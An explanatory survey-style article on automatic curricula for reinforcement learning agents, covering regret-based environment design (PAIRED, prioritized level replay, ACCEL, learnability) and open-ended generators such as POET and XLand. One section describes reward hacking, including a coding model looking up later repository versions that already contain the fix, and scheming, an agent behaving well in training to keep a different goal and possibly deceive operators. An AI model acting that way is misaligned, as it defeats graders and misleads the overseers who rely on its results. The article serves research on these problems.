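# Automatic curricula and open-ended environment generation for training agents

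## Environments, rewards and goals

An automatic curriculum is a training sequence that an algorithm chooses according to what an agent can currently do. Researchers use such curricula in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent acts, receives a score and adjusts itself to score higher. People used to build most training environments by hand, but increasingly an algorithm selects them or another model writes them. The most ambitious version, open-ended generation, keeps producing environments that are both new and learnable, with no fixed end point. This gives agents far more varied practice, but researchers disagree about what goals agents develop as a result.

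### The reinforcement learning loop

The agent is the program being trained, and the environment is the world it acts in. *A Brief Survey of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes the basic cycle. At each step the agent observes a state and takes an action; the environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, and in current systems a neural network computes it. The return is the sum of rewards over time, usually with later rewards counting for less: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the network to increase the expected return.

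*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) used a game called RandomMazes, in which an algorithm generates a square maze between 3 and 25 cells wide. The state consists of the maze's layout and the positions of the agent and the goal. The agent sees only the 9-by-9 patch of cells around it, so a good policy has to use memory as well as the current view. Its actions are moves to adjacent empty cells. The agent receives a fixed reward for reaching the goal, which ends the episode. Otherwise, the episode ends after 500 steps. With the discount factor of 0.999, a reward of 1 is worth about 0.97 if it is 30 steps away and about 0.74 if it is 300 steps away, so training favours short routes.

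The same cycle applies to a language model that repairs software. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at environment start-ups and AI laboratories for the research organisation Epoch AI, describe a common task in which the model is given a snapshot of a code repository with some failing tests and told to fix the bug. The state is the contents of the files and the machine they run on. The actions are pieces of text, some of them commands to the machine, and the policy is the model, which conditions each action on everything it has seen and done so far. At the end, a program runs the tests, and the reward might be 1 if they pass and 0 if they do not.

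An update rule converts rewards into changes in the model. In group relative policy optimization, a widely used rule, the model attempts the same task several times. Each attempt's "advantage" is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives the full equations. If two of eight attempts pass, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each passing attempt has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failing one about −0.58. The update makes the text of the passing attempts more likely and that of the failing ones less likely. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

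### Environment, level, task and grader

An environment is a simulated world, including its rules, starting states and reward. A level is one concrete setting of the environment's free parameters. For example, RandomMazes is an environment, and each maze it can generate is a level. A task is one assignment within an environment, and a grader is the code, test suite or model that turns an agent's attempt into a reward. One of Barber and Denain's examples of an environment is a copy of a holiday-rental website. Finding the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a given city is a task in it, and the grader checks the answer.

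The field uses these terms more loosely. *Automatic Curriculum Learning For Deep RL* (Portelas, Colas and colleagues, 2020) uses "task" for a whole decision problem with its own states, rules and rewards. At companies that sell environments, some people use "environment" for a single software container with one task inside, and others use it for a collection of containers with many tasks.

### Why a fixed set runs out

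An agent can do well on a fixed set of levels by learning things that are true only of those levels. Cobbe and colleagues measured this effect by training agents on a limited number of mazes and testing them on unseen mazes from the same generator. Agents trained on 1,000 mazes scored 92% on those mazes and 68% on new ones. With 16,000 training mazes the gap was still about 12 points, and it closed only at around 128,000, where both scores reached 99%. These mazes are very simple, and it is unknown how many levels a richer environment would need.

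More levels can also improve an agent's performance on the levels it trains on. In a harder platform game from the same experiments, agents trained on 1,600 levels finished with a score of about 10 on those levels, while agents with an unlimited supply reached about 16 after the same amount of training. Cobbe and colleagues attribute this to an implicit curriculum in the spread of levels, which lets agents learn skills that transfer from one level to another. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) built on this approach with Procgen, a suite of 16 games in which an algorithm generates the layout, artwork and object placement, so that an agent can't succeed by memorising a handful of layouts.

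Learning also stops when a model masters its tasks. A fixed dataset doesn't get harder as the learner improves, and once a language model passes every task, the advantages all go to zero. Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) observed this in *RLVE*, using an environment where the model sorts arrays and the difficulty sets the array's length. When they capped the difficulty at a low level, the share of problems on which the model's attempts differed in reward fell to zero, and learning stalled. A very wide range of difficulty preserved some learning signal, but few of the problems suited the model and it learned inefficiently. To avoid both problems, they raised the maximum difficulty by one step whenever the model got 90% of the problems at the current maximum right.

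Zeng and colleagues' larger test started with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had stopped improving on a set of about 136,000 problems. Another 3,600 GPU-hours on the same problems raised its average over six reasoning benchmarks by 0.49 points, while about 1,100 GPU-hours on 400 new environments with adaptive difficulty raised it by 3.37 points. This comparison changed both the training material and the adaptivity, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. To test adaptivity separately, they trained four models on the same 256 environments with either adaptive or fixed difficulty. Adaptive difficulty gave better results, even though the fixed range covered every difficulty the adaptive runs had reached. Accuracy on 50 held-out environments also rose as they increased the number of training environments from 1 to 4, 16 and 256. A single environment can produce unlimited problems, so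 the number of problems cannot explain that gain.

People can still build environments by hand, as Zeng and colleagues did for all 400 of theirs, but this is expensive. Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly put the price of one task at $200 to $2,000, and one put the price of a high-quality replica of a product like Slack at around $300,000.

### Randomization and curricula

The simplest way to automate the supply of training levels is to draw them at random from a fixed distribution, which is called domain randomization. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, demonstrated this early on with a vision network rather than an acting agent. They randomized the textures, lights, camera position and clutter of a simulated tabletop, and the network then located real objects to within about 1.5 cm on average without additional training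 in the real world. The idea was that if the simulations varied enough, the real world would fall within the range of variation the network could already handle.

*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) uses a navigation game to illustrate a weakness of training agents in randomized environments. Randomly placed blocks rarely form walls, so an agent trained among them may fail in an actual maze. The distribution of environments also stays the same as the agent improves.

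An automatic curriculum chooses levels to suit the agent. Portelas and colleagues trace the idea of ordered practice to a 1985 scheme for teaching a controller to balance a pole on a cart, starting with long, light poles and moving towards short, heavy ones. They define a curriculum as a function from the record of past interactions to the next task. The best function gives the agent the highest performance on a set of target tasks after N steps of training. This performance is hard to optimise directly, so practical methods use a substitute that can be measured during training, such as how fast the agent is improving. Dennis and colleagues use regret, the gap between the best return achievable in a level and the return the agent gets. They call the general problem unsupervised environment design, in which people supply an environment with free parameters and an algorithm turns it into a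 distribution of levels suited to the agent. A curriculum can also change the starting states, opponents, goals and reward.

### Reward, behaviour and goal

The reward a designer writes and the behaviour that training reinforces are both distinct from the goal the trained agent acts on. Everyday talk about what an agent "wants" tends to conflate the three.

The reward is a rule outside the agent, such as ten points for touching a coin. It enters training only as a number that makes some actions more likely and others less likely, so the network does not have to represent the rule itself. Training reinforces what the agent did on the way to the reward, including actions that did not help to earn it. The agent's goal is what it steers towards when circumstances change. Watching the agent in training may not reveal its goal, because several goals can fit the same behaviour.

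In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents in CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts on the left and the coin lies at the far right. When they moved the coin after training, the agents still dodged the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The reward was for the coin, but training reinforced running to the right past hazards, and the goal that best fits the agents' later behaviour is to move right.

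The training method also used a second network, a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. Its estimates were highest at the wall where the level ends, and having a coin in the level made no discernible difference to them. When Langosco and colleagues made that wall passable, the agent went straight through it, past the spot the critic rated highest, in all 114 trials in which it got there. The agent and the critic had therefore learned different proxies for the same correct reward in a single training run.

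A fixed routine can look purposeful, so describing an agent as having a goal needs some justification. Langosco and colleagues propose a test that compares two explanations of an agent's path, one in which it comes from something that maximises a reward function R and one in which it comes from a "device", a policy with no objective. The agent counts as goal-directed if the path is more probable on the first explanation, averaged over the candidate reward functions, and Bayes' rule then gives the odds on which R it is pursuing. In a small grid world, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 of being goal-directed for a policy that reliably walked to the wrong square, and about 0.07 for a policy that got stuck when its starting point moved. Langosco and colleagues concede that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments, so researchers infer the goals of bigger systems more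 informally from their behaviour.

### Proxies, hacks and schemes

Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent keeps its abilities in new situations but uses them to pursue a proxy goal, one that earned nearly the same reward as the intended goal in training but differs from it elsewhere. The CoinRun agent, for example, cleared every hazard but missed the coin. In the other standard example, agents learned to find cheese in the corner of a maze and later went to the corner when the cheese was not there. Langosco and colleagues also built a game in which agents earned reward only for opening chests. Keys were scarce in training, and the agents came to collect them for their own sake.

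Reward hacking is earning reward by exploiting a flaw in the grader instead of doing the task. A coding model does this when it looks up later versions of the repository, which already contain the fix. General goal pursuit is pursuing an objective across many contexts, including ones unlike those in training. The term applies whatever the objective is. It would cover a model trained only on code that also sought a passing mark from whatever checker it met in a spreadsheet or on a booking site, as well as one that honestly tried to do the assigned task there.

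Reward hacking and goal misgeneralization call for different repairs. A reward-hacking agent scores high on the reward as written, so the designer can look for the fault in the grader. In goal misgeneralization, the agent scores low once the setting changes, and the grader may be flawless. Making the agent more competent does not fix the problem either. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with a model of how the world works and a separate, biased model of what is rewarding. Improving the world model would make the agent less clumsy in new situations, but could also make it more effective at pursuing the wrong goal.

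Scheming is behaving well in training in order to keep a different goal. It requires an objective that extends beyond the current task and enough understanding of the situation to see that training could change that objective. An agent that has only learned a proxy, such as a habit of running right, has no reason to protect it. Langosco and colleagues suggest that an agent competently pursuing a wrong goal might deceive its operators, though none of their agents did anything like this.

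Training on more varied levels could make an agent either more or less likely to learn the intended goal. Varied levels include more cases in which a proxy and the intended goal require different actions, so the reward has more chances to correct the agent. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels made the agent much more likely to pursue the coin. But variety may also favour an agent that can plan towards an objective in any level over one that relies on a set of local routines. If such a planner had the wrong objective and understood its training, it could deliberately earn full reward on every level, and the reward would then no longer distinguish it from an agent with the right objective.

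Researchers and commentators hold three views on how training in constantly changing, machine-generated environments affects an agent's goals. The first is that it teaches the intended goal, because a generator that searches for the agent's failures will find the levels where pursuing a proxy goal loses reward. The second is that it selects for general goal pursuit, because no fixed routine keeps working as the environment changes. The third is that it leaves habits tied to their context, each reinforced in the kind of situation where it earned reward.

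## Choosing training environments by regret

A generator that searches for levels where an agent fails also needs a criterion for which of those levels are worth training on. An agent fails in a maze with no route to the goal, for example, but learns nothing from practising there. In 2020, Dennis and colleagues introduced unsupervised environment design (UED), a framework that treats the choice of levels as a problem in decision theory. They proposed choosing levels by regret, and most later methods either adopt this approach or try to fix its flaws.

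### From a policy to a distribution of levels

Dennis and colleagues add a set of free parameters, Θ, to the usual formal description of an environment. In their maze game, the parameters are the positions of the agent, the goal and the blocks. In a simulated robot, they could be extra forces on the joints, set anew at every time step. One complete choice of parameter values, θ, gives one level.

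A UED method maps the agent's current policy to a probability distribution over these settings. The agent trains on levels drawn from that distribution, and as its policy changes, the method produces a new distribution.

The paper compares three such functions and matches each to an older principle for making decisions when the probabilities of different circumstances are unknown. Domain randomization draws settings uniformly, whatever the policy, which corresponds to Laplace's principle of insufficient reason. Minimax training picks the level on which the current policy earns the least reward, which corresponds to the statistician Abraham Wald's maximin principle of favouring the option with the best worst-case result. Minimax regret, the statistician Leonard Savage's principle, favours the option with the smallest worst-case gap between its result and the best result possible in the same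 circumstances.

Minimax training has an obvious flaw in the maze game. The lowest return comes from a maze with no route to the goal, so an adversary that earns reward for low returns learns to wall the goal in. The flaw is in the principle as well as the training: once the set contains an impossible level, every policy has the same worst case, and maximin gives no reason to prefer one policy to another. Regret avoids this by comparing the agent with the best policy for the same level:

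Regret(π, θ) = U(π*, θ) − U(π, θ)

Here U is the expected return and π* is the optimal policy for level θ. In an impossible maze both terms are zero. The minimax regret policy minimizes the largest regret over all levels.

Dennis and colleagues prove a guarantee for minimax regret when levels have a clear notion of success. Suppose every success has a higher reward than every failure, and the gap between the worst success and the best failure is wider than the spread of rewards within either class. If some policy succeeds on every solvable level, minimax regret will select a policy that does so. A policy that fails on a solvable level has regret of at least the gap there, whereas a policy that succeeds wherever possible has regret of at most the larger of the two spreads on any level. The condition holds if rewards for success range from 0.8 to 1 and the reward for failure is 0. If the reward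 for a slow success can be as low as 0.3, the spread is 0.7 and the gap only 0.3, so the guarantee no longer applies.

### PAIRED

Computing regret requires the optimal policy for each level, which is rarely available. Dennis and colleagues replace it with a second agent that learns alongside the first. Their algorithm, Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design (PAIRED), trains three networks. The protagonist is the agent the designers want to train, the antagonist is a second agent that attempts the same levels, and the adversary builds the levels. Each round of training has four steps:

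1. The adversary builds a level. In the maze game it sees the whole map and places the agent, then the goal, then one block at a time.
2. The protagonist and the antagonist each play the level several times.
3. The algorithm estimates regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
4. The adversary and the antagonist receive this number as their reward, the protagonist receives its negative, and all three networks update.

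Three example levels show what the adversary learns to build. The last column gives the reward a minimax adversary would receive, which is the negative of the protagonist's return.

| Level | Antagonist's return | Protagonist's return | Regret | Minimax adversary's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsolvable | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mastered | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Frontier | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 | −0.4 |

The minimax adversary does best with the unsolvable level, while the PAIRED adversary does best with the frontier level. Regret can also favour easier levels over harder ones. If agents earn more for finishing quickly, the antagonist might get 0.9 on a short maze and 0.6 on a long one. If the protagonist fails both, the short maze has the higher regret. The PAIRED adversary therefore has an incentive to build the easiest level that the protagonist cannot yet solve, and to build harder ones as the protagonist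 improves.

Regret depends on the reward the designer wrote. An agent that always runs right has high regret on a CoinRun level where the coin isn't at the right end, so searching for high-regret levels can expose a proxy goal. But a level also has high regret if the antagonist has found a flaw in the grader and the protagonist has not.

In the maze experiments, PAIRED's levels grew steadily more complex, with longer routes to the goal, but the other methods' levels did not. Dennis and colleagues then tested the agents on mazes designed by people, with 10 trials for each of five training runs. On a maze called Labyrinth, PAIRED agents succeeded in 40% of trials, minimax agents in 10% and domain randomization agents in none. On a harder one called Maze, PAIRED agents succeeded in only 18% and the others in none. The methods differed much less on simple layouts. Dennis and colleagues attribute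 the transfer to the complexity of PAIRED's levels, which looked similar to parts of a maze within the agent's limited field of view, although nobody had specified what a maze is.

A second experiment used a simulated one-legged hopper, with an adversary that applied torques to its joints. The experimenters raised the limit on the adversary's strength over 300 rounds. At full strength, the minimax adversary drove the hopper's reward to zero for the rest of training, while the PAIRED adversary kept the task feasible.

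Dennis and colleagues also prove that PAIRED's protagonist follows a minimax regret policy if the three networks reach a Nash equilibrium and the antagonist and adversary jointly play their best response. At a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing its strategy alone. The proof treats the antagonist and adversary as a single player, which makes the game zero-sum.

### Replaying and editing levels

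In practice the antagonist is only another learner, and the adversary can exploit accidental differences between the two agents. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021) found in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* that PAIRED often built simple racing tracks that happened to suit the antagonist. The adversary also learns by gradual updates, so it responds slowly when the agents change.

Prioritized level replay (PLR) avoids both problems by not training a generator. In *Prioritized Level Replay*, Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2020) take random levels from an existing generator, score each one after the agent plays it, and replay the high-scoring ones more often. The original score is the average size, over the episode, of the critic's error in predicting the return. This error is small on levels the agent has mastered, and also on levels far beyond the agent, where the return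 is always zero and the critic learns to predict zero. It stays large on levels where the agent has begun to succeed but not yet reliably.

PLR ranks the levels by score and samples them in proportion to 1/rank, adjusted by a temperature setting. With three levels and a temperature of 1, the probabilities are about 55%, 27% and 18%. Scores go out of date as the policy changes, so the method mixes in a second distribution that favours levels the agent has not played for a long time:

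P(replay) = (1 − ρ) · P(score) + ρ · P(staleness)

Experiments with Prioritized Level Replay (PLR) used 200 training levels for each of the 16 Procgen games. PLR significantly improved performance on unseen levels in 10 of the games. Combined with the leading image-augmentation method of the time, it raised average test return more than 76% above the standard baseline.

PLR had no guarantee like PAIRED's until Jiang and colleagues proved one in 2021. They model training as a game between a student and two teachers, one choosing levels by regret and the other at random. Let p be the share of training on levels from the regret-based teacher, and let returns lie between B⁻ and B⁺. At equilibrium, the student's worst-case regret is within 2(B⁺ − B⁻)(1 − p) of the best possible. If returns run from 0 to 1 and half the training uses random levels, this margin is 1, which is already the largest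 regret possible, so the guarantee rules nothing out. With 10% random levels the margin is 0.2, and with none it is 0.

The robust version of PLR therefore plays random levels only to score them, and updates the policy only on levels it replays. It also replaces the critic-error score with an estimate of regret. Although the agent learns from less data, it transferred better to human-designed mazes and Formula 1 tracks than agents trained with the original PLR or PAIRED. The guarantee still assumes that training reaches equilibrium and that the scores measure regret accurately.

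A replay method can only choose among the levels its generator produces. In 2022 Parker-Holder and colleagues addressed this with ACCEL, which adds an editing step to PLR. ACCEL takes levels with high scores and makes random changes to them, such as adding or removing a wall in a maze. Many small edits can add up to difficult levels that a random generator would almost never produce in one step. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) point out in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* that the edits are still unguided, so ACCEL learns which levels to edit but not how to change them.

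### Estimating regret

All these replay methods depend on a regret estimate that does not need the optimal policy. Two are common. Positive value loss averages the amounts by which the agent did better than the critic predicted, ignoring the steps where it did worse. Maximum Monte Carlo takes the highest return the agent has ever achieved on the level, R_max, and subtracts the critic's prediction V, averaged over the T steps of the episode:

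MaxMC = (1/T) Σ (R_max − V(s_t))

Both can go wrong in simple cases. Suppose the agent always earns 1 on a level but the critic predicts only 0.7. Maximum Monte Carlo gives a score of 0.3, although the true regret is zero. If the agent has never solved a level, R_max is 0 and the score is close to zero, although the true regret may be as high as 1.

Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, checked how much this matters in JaxNav, a robot-navigation simulator in which the agent senses obstacles only by range readings. They collected 2,500 levels, spread evenly from those an agent never solved to those it always solved, and compared each level's score with the agent's success rate. Maximum Monte Carlo correlated slightly with success rate but not with whether a level was at the edge of the agent's ability. Positive value loss tracked the edge of ability somewhat better, but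 it varied so much that levels the agent had already mastered often scored highly. The agents were therefore spending much of their training on levels they could already solve. Rutherford and colleagues suspect this happens because the critic predicts returns poorly when the agent sees so little of its surroundings. They analyzed one trained agent in one simulator, so the problem may be larger or smaller elsewhere.

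Their alternative is to score a level by its learnability, p(1 − p), where p is the share of attempts on which the agent succeeds. The score is 0.25 when the agent succeeds half the time, 0.09 when it succeeds 90% of the time, and zero when it always or never succeeds. The formula can be read as the chance of success multiplied by the room for improvement. It is also the variance of a pass-or-fail reward, which must be above zero for group relative policy optimization to learn from a task.

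A hard but solvable level can have high regret and low learnability. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, an agent that solves such a level 10% of the time has a regret of 0.9, close to the maximum, but the level's learnability is only 0.09.

The resulting method, Sampling for Learnability, by default runs the agent on 5,000 random levels, keeps the 1,000 with the highest learnability, trains for 50 updates on an even mix of those and new random levels, and then repeats. To test robustness, Rutherford and colleagues drew 10,000 random solvable levels and measured each agent's performance on the small percentage where it did worst. Sampling for Learnability beat PLR, ACCEL and domain randomization on this test in single-robot JaxNav, and it also beat the comparison methods in two grid-world environments. On the usual set of hand-designed mazes, most methods performed about equally.

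In single-robot JaxNav, Rutherford and colleagues trained an agent on levels with a high failure rate, 1 − p, using only levels they knew to be solvable. This score is close to true regret, and the agent did as well as one trained on levels chosen by learnability. The earlier methods therefore seem to fall short because they estimate regret poorly. Without the restriction to solvable levels, the same score failed because impossible levels have a success rate of zero and so get the highest score.

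Learnability requires many attempts at each level to measure the success rate, and Rutherford and colleagues' version works only in deterministic environments where each attempt either succeeds or fails. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) nonetheless uses learnability in place of the two regret estimates, citing their poor correlation with it.

Mead and colleagues added a key and a locked door to the standard mazes, and agents trained by learnability performed poorly on test mazes that required the key. PLR with either of the common regret estimates did extremely badly. In most random mazes the agent can walk around the door, so a good curriculum has to find the few that teach the hardest skill by forcing the agent to fetch the key first. Mead and colleagues suggest that the final result of an attempt may carry too little information, since it leaves out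 everything the agent did along the way.

One proposed estimate of regret, maximised negative advantage, is based on moments when the agent was in a good position and then lost it. Suppose the critic predicts a return of 0.3 at the start of a maze. The agent picks up the key, the prediction rises to 0.8, and then the agent wanders off and runs out of time. Ignoring discounting, and assuming the critic is right and the maze is deterministic, a better policy could have earned at least 0.8 from the start, so the regret is at least 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. The full method averages such estimates over the episode.

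Because the critic may overestimate returns on impossible levels, Mead and colleagues set the score to zero for any level the agent has never solved. This also gives a score of zero to solvable levels that the agent has not solved yet. Even so, the new estimate made PLR the best of the existing methods on the key mazes.

Mead and colleagues also returned to PAIRED's idea of a trained generator. Building a whole maze before the agent enters it makes it hard for the generator to learn, because one score covers every block, including blocks the agent never saw. Their generator builds each part of the maze only as it comes into the agent's view, and receives a reward for that part. It outperformed every replay method on the key mazes, and its lead grew when they enlarged the training mazes from 13 cells across to 17 and 21. Random generators find useful levels less often as the space of possible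 levels grows, which favours a generator that learns. Training took about four times as long as with PLR or ACCEL.

### When regret cannot fall

Even if regret were known exactly, there would still be a problem that Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, call regret stagnation. They describe two T-shaped mazes that look identical to the agent, with the goal at the left end of the bar in one and at the right end in the other. The agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for choosing the wrong end. Since it cannot tell which maze it is in, it can do no better than pick a side at random, for an average return of 0. The best policy for each maze gets a return of 1, so the regret is 1 on both, and training cannot reduce it.

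Suppose the environment also contains ordinary mazes that give a reward of 0.9 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. Regret on these mazes can't exceed 0.9, so an adversary that maximises regret will split its choices evenly between the two T-mazes and never choose an ordinary one. The agent satisfies the minimax regret objective even if it can't solve ordinary mazes, although it could learn to solve them without doing any worse on the T-mazes. Selecting mazes by learnability has the same problem, because an agent that guesses at random in a T-maze succeeds half the time, and that success rate gives the highest possible learnability score.

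Beukman and colleagues refine the objective by applying it repeatedly. They first find a minimax regret policy and the levels its adversary uses. They then fix the agent's behaviour in every situation that can arise on those levels and play the regret game again on the remaining levels, where the agent can change its behaviour only in new situations. In the example, the first round fixes the agent's behaviour in the T-mazes and the second trains it on ordinary mazes. Beukman and colleagues prove that each round keeps the original worst-case guarantee and never raises the highest regret among the remaining levels.

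Because earlier behaviour is fixed, the agent has to act as it did before when a new level begins like an old one, even if something else would work better. The accompanying algorithm, ReMiDi, trains a new policy and a new adversary in each round. It then combines the policies, using an earlier one for as long as the agent's observations match the earlier levels. In the experiments, ReMiDi clearly outperformed standard regret-based training where much of the regret was irreducible. Beukman and colleagues present it as a proof of concept, and running it until every level has appeared would be infeasible in a large environment.

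### Whether training reaches the equilibrium

The guarantees for PAIRED and robust PLR hold at an equilibrium, but neither proof shows that training reaches one. Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, argue that PAIRED probably does not reach one. Both players in its game are neural networks, and optimisation theory has few results for games in which neither player's problem is convex.

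Monette and colleagues simplify the adversary's side. Instead of a network that builds levels, their adversary is a list of probabilities, y, over a fixed set of levels. The agent, with parameters x, and the adversary play the game

min over x, max over y: Σ yᵢ · sᵢ(x) + α · H(y)

where sᵢ is the agent's regret on level i and H is entropy, which is larger when the probabilities are more even. The entropy term stops the adversary from putting everything on one level and gives it a single best answer to any policy. For the unsolvable, mastered and frontier levels in the earlier table, with α = 0.5, that answer is about 21%, 21% and 58%.

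They prove that if the adversary learns much faster than the agent, at some point in training the agent reaches a policy that no small change to its parameters would noticeably improve. This is the first convergence guarantee in the field, but it is only local. The policy may not be the best available, and training may end with a different one.

The practical version of the method differs from the one in the proof. It replaces low-scoring levels during training, uses a different update rule for the agent and sometimes scores levels by learnability, which breaks the zero-sum structure that the proof requires. It outperformed earlier methods on two of three benchmarks. In simple mazes, where the researchers could compute regret exactly, the regret version was by far the most robust on the worst levels. In XLand-Minigrid, a harder grid world where they could not compute it exactly, the method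 improved on earlier work only when it scored levels by learnability, so the proof's guarantee does not cover that result.

The agent's own network can also limit what a curriculum achieves. In *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula*, Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues (2026) trained agents in Kinetix, a simulator that generates physics puzzles from shapes, joints and thrusters. With the most complex puzzles, PLR kept prioritizing levels that the agent rarely solved and that had low learnability. Meanwhile, the network's weights grew, and the critic became worse at ranking situations by how well they would turn out. PLR uses the critic to score levels, so a deteriorating critic affects which levels the agent sees next.

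Obando-Ceron and colleagues then limited the size of the weights and changed the critic to predict a distribution over possible returns instead of a single number, without changing the rule for choosing levels. Performance rose under PLR, ACCEL and Sampling for Learnability. In a longer run on the simplest puzzles, the unmodified agent's return declined after two billion steps, while the modified agent's was still rising at five billion. Domain randomization also improved, so the problem is not limited to adaptive curricula. The tests cover only one simulator and one learning algorithm, but they suggest that the learner causes some of the failures that appear to come from level selection.

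## Generating environments by novelty and interest

Regret-based methods look for the levels where an agent falls furthest short of the best achievable performance. Methods in a second tradition, which grew out of research on artificial evolution, keep a growing collection of environments and add new ones because they differ from those already in it. They don't aim for a target level or a worst case. Their supporters take as their model biological evolution, which, without aiming for either, produced tall trees and the giraffes that eat from them.

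### POET

Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) turned this idea into an algorithm, Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET), before PAIRED appeared. POET maintains a list of environments, each paired with an agent that trains in it. In the experiments, each environment is a two-dimensional obstacle course, and each agent is a neural network that controls a two-legged walker. A few numbers describe each course, such as the ranges of stump heights and gap widths and the roughness of the ground. The walker earns reward for moving forward, loses a little for tilting its body or straining its joints, and loses 100 points for falling. It solves a course by reaching the end with a score of at least 230.

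A POET run starts with flat ground and an untrained walker. At regular intervals, POET picks courses on which the paired walker scores at least 200, copies them and randomly changes some of their parameters. Each of the 512 copies starts with a clone of its parent's walker. POET then applies a minimal criterion, keeping a copy only if the cloned walker scores between 50 and 300 on it. This removes courses that are too hard or too easy for the walker to learn much from.

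POET ranks the remaining courses by novelty. If e is the list of numbers describing a new course, and e₁ to e₅ describe the five most similar courses among all those POET has ever admitted, then

Novelty(e) = (1/5) Σ ‖e − eⱼ‖

which is the average distance to those five. Starting with the most novel course, POET tries out every current walker on it, checks the minimal criterion again with the best one, and admits the course if it passes. Once the list is full, at 20 courses in the main experiments, the oldest drop out.

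Meanwhile, each walker trains on its own course. The training method, evolution strategies, tries many random variations of the network's weights and shifts the weights towards the variations that scored well. POET also regularly tests walkers on each other's courses, both as they are and after one training step there. If a walker from another course outscores the current one, POET replaces the current walker with a copy of the higher-scoring one.

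In one run, the walker on flat ground learned to move forward in a crouch. POET copied it to a new course with small stumps, where it often stumbled, and after several hundred rounds of training it learned to stand up and jump. POET then copied this walker back to the flat course, where it improved to a score of 349. A crouching walker trained only on the flat course scored 309 after the same amount of training, and further training there did not get it to stand. About half of all attempts to replace a course's current walker with one from another course succeeded. When Wang and colleagues disabled transfer, POET solved no courses in the hardest of their three difficulty classes.

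### Courses that direct training could not solve

Wang and colleagues also trained new walkers from scratch, with the same learning method, on courses that POET had created and solved. On three courses, one with wide gaps, one with rough ground and one with high stumps, the best scores from five attempts were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6. The walkers had learned to stop at the first difficult obstacle, which avoids the penalty for falling.

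A stronger comparison used a gradual curriculum, which began with flat ground and made the obstacles more like those of the target course each time the walker scored 200. This often worked for courses in the easiest class but failed in the two harder ones.

Both comparisons favour POET, because the researchers chose the targets from courses it had already solved. POET can't be aimed at a course chosen in advance. The curriculum also received only as much training as POET used on the line of courses that led to the target, not counting POET's work on other branches. The results therefore don't show that POET needs less training to reach a given goal. They do suggest that useful practice for a hard course may come from courses that a curriculum designed to lead directly to it would leave out.

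### Enhanced POET

POET's novelty score depends on numbers that someone has to choose for each new kind of environment, and differences in those numbers may not matter to the agents. For example, widening a gap by a fixed amount counts the same whether or not it makes the gap too wide to jump. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) instead compares courses by how the walkers rank on them. The algorithm runs all current and past walkers on a course, limits extreme scores, and converts the scores to ranks between −0.5 and 0.5. Suppose three walkers get ranks of (0.5, 0, −0.5) on flat ground and (−0.5, 0, 0.5) on a course with stumps. The distance between these lists is about 1.41, so the courses count as very different. If the walkers rank in the same order on a bumpier course as on flat ground, the distance between those two courses is zero.

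Because this measure doesn't use the course's parameters, the researchers could replace the fixed list of obstacles with a small evolving network that sets the height of the ground at each point. They also made transfer stricter by requiring a visiting walker to beat the best of the resident's last five scores, both before and after a training step. On the original courses, the new novelty measure needed about 82% more computation to match the old one's results, while the stricter transfer rule saved about 20%.

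Wang and colleagues tracked progress by counting the courses that were neither too easy nor too hard for all the walkers so far and that POET later solved. The original POET's count levelled off after about 20,000 rounds, while the enhanced version's was still rising at 60,000. The two versions differed in the algorithm and the possible courses, but Wang and colleagues attribute the original's plateau to its limited set of obstacles. They expect the enhanced version to eventually plateau too, because the walker can physically cross only so many kinds of ground.

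### XLand

POET produces a specialist for each course. Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, trained agents at DeepMind to handle a whole space of tasks, XLand, with a single network. Each task combines three elements:

- **A world** is a three-dimensional landscape of tiles and ramps, with coloured objects and up to three players. An algorithm generates the layout and starting positions.
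- **A game** gives each player a goal built from simple relations such as "hold", "near", "on" and "see". One goal might be to hold a purple sphere while near a yellow one, or else to see the opponent. In hide and seek, one player's goal is to see the other, and the other's is not to be seen.
- **Co-players** are the policies that control the other players. At first they stand still or act at random, and later they include agents from earlier stages of training.

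At each of 900 time steps, a player earns a reward of 1 if its goal is satisfied. The researchers estimate that worlds of 9 by 9 tiles allow more than 10¹⁶ layouts and that the relations allow more than 10³⁷ two-player games.

Most of these tasks would be too easy or too hard for any given agent, so a filter tests each proposed task by running the agent and a random policy ten times each. The task enters training only if the random policy does badly and the agent usually beats it by some margin but rarely gets a high score. The thresholds for these conditions change during training. A population of agents trains in parallel with different thresholds, and copies of the better agents, with slightly altered settings, replace the worse ones.

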